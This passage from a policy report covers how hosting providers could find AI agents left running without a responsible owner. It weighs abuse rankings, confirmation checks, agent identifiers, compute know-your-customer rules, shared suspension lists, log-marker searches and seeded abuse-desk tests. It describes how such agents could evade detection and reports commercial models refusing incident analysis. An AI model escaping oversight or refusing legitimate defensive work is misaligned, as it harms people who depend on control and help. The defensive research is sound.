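Comparing abuse by location can also mislead. eco warns that people may be more likely to report abuse in some regions than others. Spamhaus found that many controllers that appeared to be in the Seychelles belonged to hosts with only a shell company there, and it advises filtering traffic by network operator instead of country.

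Providers can reasonably object to rankings that ignore all this. A cheap host with many small customers will have more abuse than an expensive one with a few banks, even if their abuse desks are equally good. Bayer and colleagues note that cheap hosts such as Contabo attract both honest and criminal customers. But hosts still bear some responsibility, because they choose their prices and sign-up checks. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suggest that regulators could raise standards where the risk is highest, for example at hosts with many popular websites, instead of only pursuing the worst-ranked hosts. They also note that attackers can easily switch among thousands of providers, which weakens the case for demanding much more of a few prominent hosts.

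Korczyński and Noroozian note that the numbers behind a ranking also don't show whether a host is negligent or criminal, and that coordinated criminals can manipulate them.

### Whether publishing rankings changes providers

There is some evidence that publicity reduces abuse. In a quasi-experiment covering 1,718 networks in eight countries, the website SpamRankings.net published which organisations sent the most spam. Outgoing spam fell by roughly 16% where it did so. He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?*, describe a field experiment with the same website and argue that poor security is partly due to organisations investing too little in it. Both projects concerned organisations' outgoing spam, much of which comes from hijacked machines that their owners would like to fix anyway, whereas a host that turns away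 a paying customer loses revenue.

Korczyński and Noroozian report that several Dutch authorities used the hosting measurements to push the market towards better security, and that comparisons of infected customers across Dutch internet providers encouraged those providers to subscribe to abuse feeds. They don't estimate how much abuse this prevented.

The evidence that Spamhaus's tables caused the recent improvements is weaker. Amazon, Google, Alibaba and Tencent all had fewer live controllers in late 2025, and Spamhaus publicly thanked the abuse desks. But there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the tables, and police were shutting down criminal hosts and malware networks at the same time. Spamhaus can also get a host's addresses blocked, so a host may clean up more to protect its customers' mail than to improve its rank.

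### A good score for a host full of quiet agents

All of these organisations count only harm that somebody has found. eco acknowledges that it will always identify only some of the phishing and malware that exists. The fraud agent would appear in the phishing tables if it copied a bank's login page, but probably not if it ran a shop that never shipped anything. Even if Spamhaus had listed the scanning agent's address, the agent wouldn't appear in any of these tables unless its server also distributed malware or controlled a botnet.

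A quiet agent would never add to a host's count of bad addresses, and it could even lower the host's rate. Suppose 5,000 of Host B's 50,000 addresses belonged to quiet agents. With 50 bad addresses, its rate would still be 10 per 10,000. If Host B then added 50,000 addresses for more of these customers, its rate would halve to 5, and it would look as if it had cleaned up its network.

Newly seen controllers are probably the most useful of these figures for finding ownerless agents. A host where criminals can easily open accounts is presumably also one where an agent could open an account in an invented name. But this figure doesn't help find abandoned agents, because real customers opened those accounts and would have passed a strict check.

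## Changes that would make ownerless agents easier to find

Abuse desks don't find out whether a person is still responsible for an account, which is what would identify an ownerless agent. Several possible changes would make someone check at sign-up, during the contract or after a complaint. These ideas were mostly meant for other problems, such as secret training of large AI models or agents that spend their users' money, so some of them fit ownerless agents badly.

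### A report category for missing owners

The easiest change is to add a new type of complaint. XARF's maintainers could add "no responsible person" to their 32 report types, and providers could add it to their web forms, as Microsoft did for suspicious applications. The complaint would then come with instructions for handling it, so the employee who opened it wouldn't have to guess where it belonged. No provider or standards body seems to have proposed this, so there is no evidence about how well it would work.

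The main drawback of this category would be the staff time spent checking reports, so providers should ask for strong evidence, such as a developer's logs, and reject reports based only on unanswered email. Developers of escaped agents would probably make the best use of the category, since they know what they are looking for and need a quick answer.

People could also use these reports to harass a competitor, or a customer with good reasons for being hard to find. A provider can limit the damage if it responds to a report only by writing to the customer and allows several weeks for a reply, unless the server is also attacking somebody. The larger weakness is that hardly anyone would report a quiet agent.

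### Asking customers to confirm that someone is there

A provider could find agents that draw no complaints by asking every customer, perhaps once a year, to confirm that a reachable person is responsible for the account. This would catch accounts whose owners die or lose interest during the long period between sign-up and the first sign of trouble. BIS's 2024 proposal raised a similar idea, but only for foreign customers' accounts that had been inactive for two years. Since 2003, domain registrars have had to remind customers every year to check their contact details, but customers don't have to reply.

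The nearest evidence comes from the address registries. More than a fifth of APNIC's members had no validated complaints mailbox in August 2026. Those members are organisations that run networks, and ordinary customers would probably do worse if the request came only by email.

Suppose a provider with 1,000,000 customers sends reminders by email, text message and post, and 1% still don't answer. If each of those 10,000 cases takes an employee ten minutes, the work takes about 1,700 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. A host with 2,000 customers would have 20 cases, which would take a little over three hours. Small hosts would have more trouble building the system than running it, but the companies that sell them billing software could build it once for all of them.

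Most of the 10,000 silent customers would be honest, so suspending them all would do a lot of harm. The provider could first refuse to rent them more servers while keeping their existing ones running. A busy company would soon notice, an abandoned agent would stop growing, and nobody's website would go offline. Some months later, the provider could briefly pause the existing servers without deleting any data.

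An agent that reads the mailbox can click a confirmation link, so the check would have to involve something only a person can do, such as a video call or a live photo with an identity document. This raises a serious privacy objection, because journalists, political dissidents and people hiding from a violent partner rent servers too, and a company that stores everyone's passport scans is an attractive target for thieves. A customer who doesn't want the host to know their name could have a lawyer or an association vouch that a living person is responsible. This works only if the intermediary checks, which the firms that forward mail for thousands of shell companies don't do.

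Yearly confirmation seems worth trying, starting with accounts that rent GPUs or keep adding servers. It is the only change here that would help find a well-behaved agent whose owner has gone.

### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, so that a bank or a shop could tell it was dealing with an agent and trace the action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). The identifier could also come with an "agent card" with more information.

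*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) applies identifiers to single instances, such as one chat session, much as a registration identifies a particular Boeing 747 and not just the type. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains how this would help after an incident. An operating system numbers each running program so that it can restrict one without stopping the others, and an agent's identifier would allow similarly targeted action. Existing login tokens don't allow this because they can't link an agent's activity at one company to its activity at another, or a helper agent to the agent that created it.

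Identifiers would let a host's abuse desk find out who is responsible for an agent. The agent or its owner would give the host an identifier when renting the server, and the host would look up the person behind it after a complaint. The identifier would need to work outside the company that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that any company on the internet can refer to. It suggests mapping each global identifier to a local one so that the agent's home organisation can confirm that the agent exists.

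There is little evidence yet from real use of agent identifiers. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, classed 77.4% of agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 as legitimate, and that 97.7% of those carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. A website that refused every agent without an identifier would therefore have turned away legitimate agents in about 76% of all agent sessions. These are one vendor's classifications, but they suggest that a missing identifier means almost nothing at present.

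Unlike shops and banks, hosts would also struggle to demand identifiers only from agents, because nearly everything that runs on a rented server is ordinary software. Chan and colleagues expect companies that deal only with agents to find it easiest to demand identifiers, and companies that also deal with ordinary software to find it harder. They think extending the system to all software could be infeasible. A host that can't tell an agent from an invoice program can't demand an identifier only from the agent.

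An identifier may also remain in use after the owner it names is gone. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that ties an agent to its operator with a biometric check, keeps identity records on a blockchain and produces a mathematical proof that the agent's code is the registered code. This makes impersonation difficult, but if the operator dies a year after registering the agent, the records will still name them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that software generates cryptographically, because they are unique without a central company issuing them. This avoids giving one issuer too much power, but if an agent can generate its own identifier, the identifier shows only that the same agent has come back, not who owns it.

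Identifiers could expire unless a person renewed them. But software might end up renewing them automatically, as it now does for most website security certificates. Renewal would therefore need the same human check as yearly confirmation, and would raise the same privacy questions. Chan and colleagues add that people could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

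By late 2026, work on standards for AI agents had started but was not finished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, suggested a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by a co-author. NIST also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found no technical standard covering the whole process by which a person hands authority to an agent, and no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

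### Reporting duties for large computing customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require computing providers to identify their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would set a threshold of computing power and adjust it over time to cover developers of the most advanced models and few others. The paper also recommends that the government build its own expertise and seek similar rules abroad, since customers could otherwise go to a provider in another country.

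The 2024 BIS proposal on foreign cloud customers addressed part of this problem. It would have required providers to check customers' identities and report foreign customers' transactions that could result in the training of large AI models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, warned of an "expansive" definition of the services covered, including content delivery networks, proxies and domain-name lookups. That definition would have helped with sites that sit behind a company like Cloudflare, but it would also have imposed bank-style paperwork on firms that never rent out a server.

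BIS's export rule of November 2026 is in force, though BIS is taking comments until January 2027. As Morrison Foerster explains, the rule counts computing power across linked data centres as well as within one, so an operator can't necessarily stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres already serving the restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence.

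All these schemes have thresholds far above the size of an ownerless agent. The government would have to lower the November threshold by a factor of about 380 to cover the two chips that Air and colleagues' largest self-copying model used. Providers would then have to report many small companies and university laboratories. Large clouds could spread the cost over millions of customers, but a host with ten employees could not, and some small hosts would probably sell their businesses or stop renting out GPUs. Egan and Heim avoid this by covering only the largest customers, and say that their scheme will not address every risk from AI.

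A trigger based on growth would suit agents better. Large clouds already limit how many servers a new account can start, and customers have to ask for more. A provider could call the customer before raising the limit. The call would take a few minutes per request and would have interrupted an agent like the one on DN42, if that agent had needed to exceed its limit.

### Sharing suspended accounts between providers

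When a host suspends an agent's account, the agent may be able to open another elsewhere. If hosts told each other about suspended accounts, an agent with copies of itself or money left would need longer to return. The time it takes to return strongly affects how much of the month the agent is online. Hosts already share IP addresses through abuse feeds, but they can learn little about a customer from an address once the account is closed.

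Mastercard runs a list of shops that lost their card-payment accounts for reasons such as fraud, and banks consult it before accepting a new shop. Hosts could share a similar list of customers they have removed, using scrambled versions of card and phone numbers. Names would be less useful because a customer who gave a false name once can make up a new one.

The payment list also shows the danger of a shared list. Shops can stay on it for five years, and a shop that a bank lists by mistake may struggle to take cards anywhere. DigitalOcean locked out Raisup, the French start-up, twice in error. With a shared list, one bad automatic decision could have shut the company out of every large cloud. If a few big providers controlled the list, they would influence who could do business on the internet, and small hosts might have to pay for access or might attract the customers everyone else had refused.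 Data-protection and competition law would apply too.

The risk is smaller if providers share the evidence and leave the decision to each company. A match could lead to an identity check instead of a refusal, and entries could expire after a year and be open to appeal. The identity check would be hard for an ownerless agent to pass but would delay a wrongly listed start-up by only an afternoon.

Hosting companies had no publicly known shared list of this kind in late 2026. The closest proposal was the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The reports would not go to other hosts, and the sponsors were concerned about China's access to advanced chips.

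### Hosts and model companies

If an agent sends its questions to a model company, that company and the host each hold part of the evidence about it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine the two parts. An authorised party, which could be a host's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker in something the agent will read. That party then asks model companies to search a short period of their logs for the marker and find the account that sent it.

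If a host's notice to the customer includes a random case number, that number is already a suitable marker. When an agent reads the notice, it normally sends the case number to the model company with the rest of the text. In Chocron and colleagues' tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, a simple search recovered every reference code the researchers had put into a conversation.

They also tested subtler markers, based on combinations of tone, topic and style, for agents whose software rewrites incoming text. With one setting, the method found 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others, which would be about 1,500 false matches if 100,000 conversations were active in the period searched. A stricter setting found 79% and wrongly matched 0.2%, or about 200. These markers would therefore give a model company a shortlist for people to review, but a single match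 wouldn't be enough to justify closing an account. The method did considerably worse in some tests against an operator who knew how it worked and tried to defeat it.

A match would not prove that an agent has no owner, because many people have an AI assistant read their email, and their case numbers would appear in the logs too. But it would give the host a second company that can check the name and payment details in its own records and cut the agent off.

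Customers may reasonably dislike hosts asking model companies to search their conversations. Chocron and colleagues reply that the search runs inside the model company, which shows the requester no unrelated content, and that companies should accept requests only from authorised parties, log them and review each match. These safeguards depend on who counts as authorised, since a government could request the same search to identify a critic's account. The method also cannot find agents that run an open model on their own rented chips.

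For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems outside human control. The interviewees trusted network traffic to model companies most as a lead. A host can collect that data, but it would mostly find agents with owners, so it is more useful for narrowing a search than for completing one. Bollinger and colleagues want standing arrangements for infrastructure companies to share data with independent monitors, with funding from outside the industry. They acknowledge that their methods are untested on real cases of lost control, because nobody had confirmed one.

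Model companies could help abuse desks investigate suspicious servers by giving verified responders accounts with fewer restrictions, though impostors would want those accounts too. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. An abuse desk that asked a commercial model to examine a suspicious server's files could meet the same refusal.

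The host and the model provider should also act together. If only the host suspends a server, a copy elsewhere can keep using the same model account. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats containing a system as separate from eliminating it, and accepts that the system may survive in the meantime while contained. For a host, containment means pausing every server on the hosting account and keeping the disks.

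### Letting someone claim the agent

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal article, discusses who should own an AI system that can't be traced to a creator. If the system is on a large provider's servers, the article suggests that ownership could go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. It also proposes bounties as a possible remedy for autonomous systems that harm society.

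A bounty would give strangers a reason to look for agents that nobody has complained about. It would also reward people for breaking into servers that turn out to have owners, and a host that could claim bounties on its own customers' agents would have a motive to declare them abandoned. Paying instead for tips that lead the host to check an account would keep most of the benefit without encouraging break-ins.

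### What had changed by late 2026

No provider or government is publicly known to have adopted a measure aimed at ownerless agents. Some have adopted measures for other purposes that would make these agents slightly easier to find.

| Change | Step it would repair | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report category | Receiving complaints | No known adoption |
| Yearly confirmation | Keeping customer details current | Address registries check complaints mailboxes, but hosts are not known to check for a person |
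| Agent identifiers | Finding who is responsible | Research prototypes and a NIST consultation |
| Duties for large computing customers | Identifying customers | US export rule in force since 19 November, limited to restricted countries; the 2024 proposal unfinished |
| Sharing suspended accounts | Stopping an agent's return | No known list among hosts; a US bill on reports to government |
| Cooperation with model companies | Investigating and cutting off | Contacts during incidents, with no known standing arrangement |
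| Claims and bounties | Noticing, and assigning responsibility | No known adoption |

### Testing an abuse desk

To tell whether any of these changes works, a provider needs to know how its abuse desk performs now. It could find out with a seeded test, in which testers rent ordinary accounts, run harmless agents on them and record what happens. Canali and colleagues did this with simpler programs more than a decade ago, as did Stratsec. Nobody seems to have published a test like this with AI agents.

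The provider's management should consent in advance, but the abuse desk should be told only that tests will happen sometime during the year. The test agents only imitate ownerless ones. A named tester must be able to stop each agent at any time, and each agent needs a spending limit, an end date and a fixed list of machines and people it may contact. The provider's lawyers would hold a sealed list of the test accounts in case something went wrong.

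Testers could recreate the three test cases fairly directly. A scanning agent would probe only machines belonging to the testers, who would then complain as the accounting firm did. A fraud agent would run a shop that search engines can't find, where volunteers who know about the test would order with dummy cards and complain in their own words. Quiet agents would translate documents for the testers. For half of these agents, a tester would send the host good evidence that the owner had gone, and nobody would report the rest. The testers should leave some notices unanswered and let the agent reply to others, because the abuse desk may handle silence and replies very differently.

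Each group also needs matching accounts with real, consenting owners. Some would run a research scanner with an opt-out page, and others a real shop whose parcel is late. Complaints about them would be mistaken, and some owners should take ten days to reply, as people on holiday do. Without these accounts, an abuse desk that suspended everybody on the first complaint would get a perfect score.

| Quantity | How to record it |
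|---|---|
| Noticed or not | Whether the provider reacted before any complaint, after one, or never |
| Time to notice | From the start of the misuse, and separately from the first complaint |
| Time to removal | Until the page, the server and the whole account stop, each timed separately |
| False suspensions | Accounts with real owners that the provider cut off, and how long they stayed off |
| Question of ownership | Whether anyone at the provider asked who was responsible, and what proof they accepted |
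| Cost | Staff minutes per case |

The testers should report median and mean times, and include agents still running when the test ends. About 96 accounts would be enough to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that a provider notices. At $5 a month each, 96 servers would cost $480 a month, far less than the testers' wages.

False suspensions are harder to measure this way. If a provider suspended none of 100 honest accounts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 customers at a provider with a million. The provider's own appeal records would be a better source, if it were willing to publish them.

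A small host couldn't handle 96 staged complaints without neglecting real victims. An industry body such as M3AAWG could place five test accounts at each of 20 small hosts and publish one result for the group. Large providers could publish how often they caught each type of agent and withhold the details of what they missed until they had fixed it.
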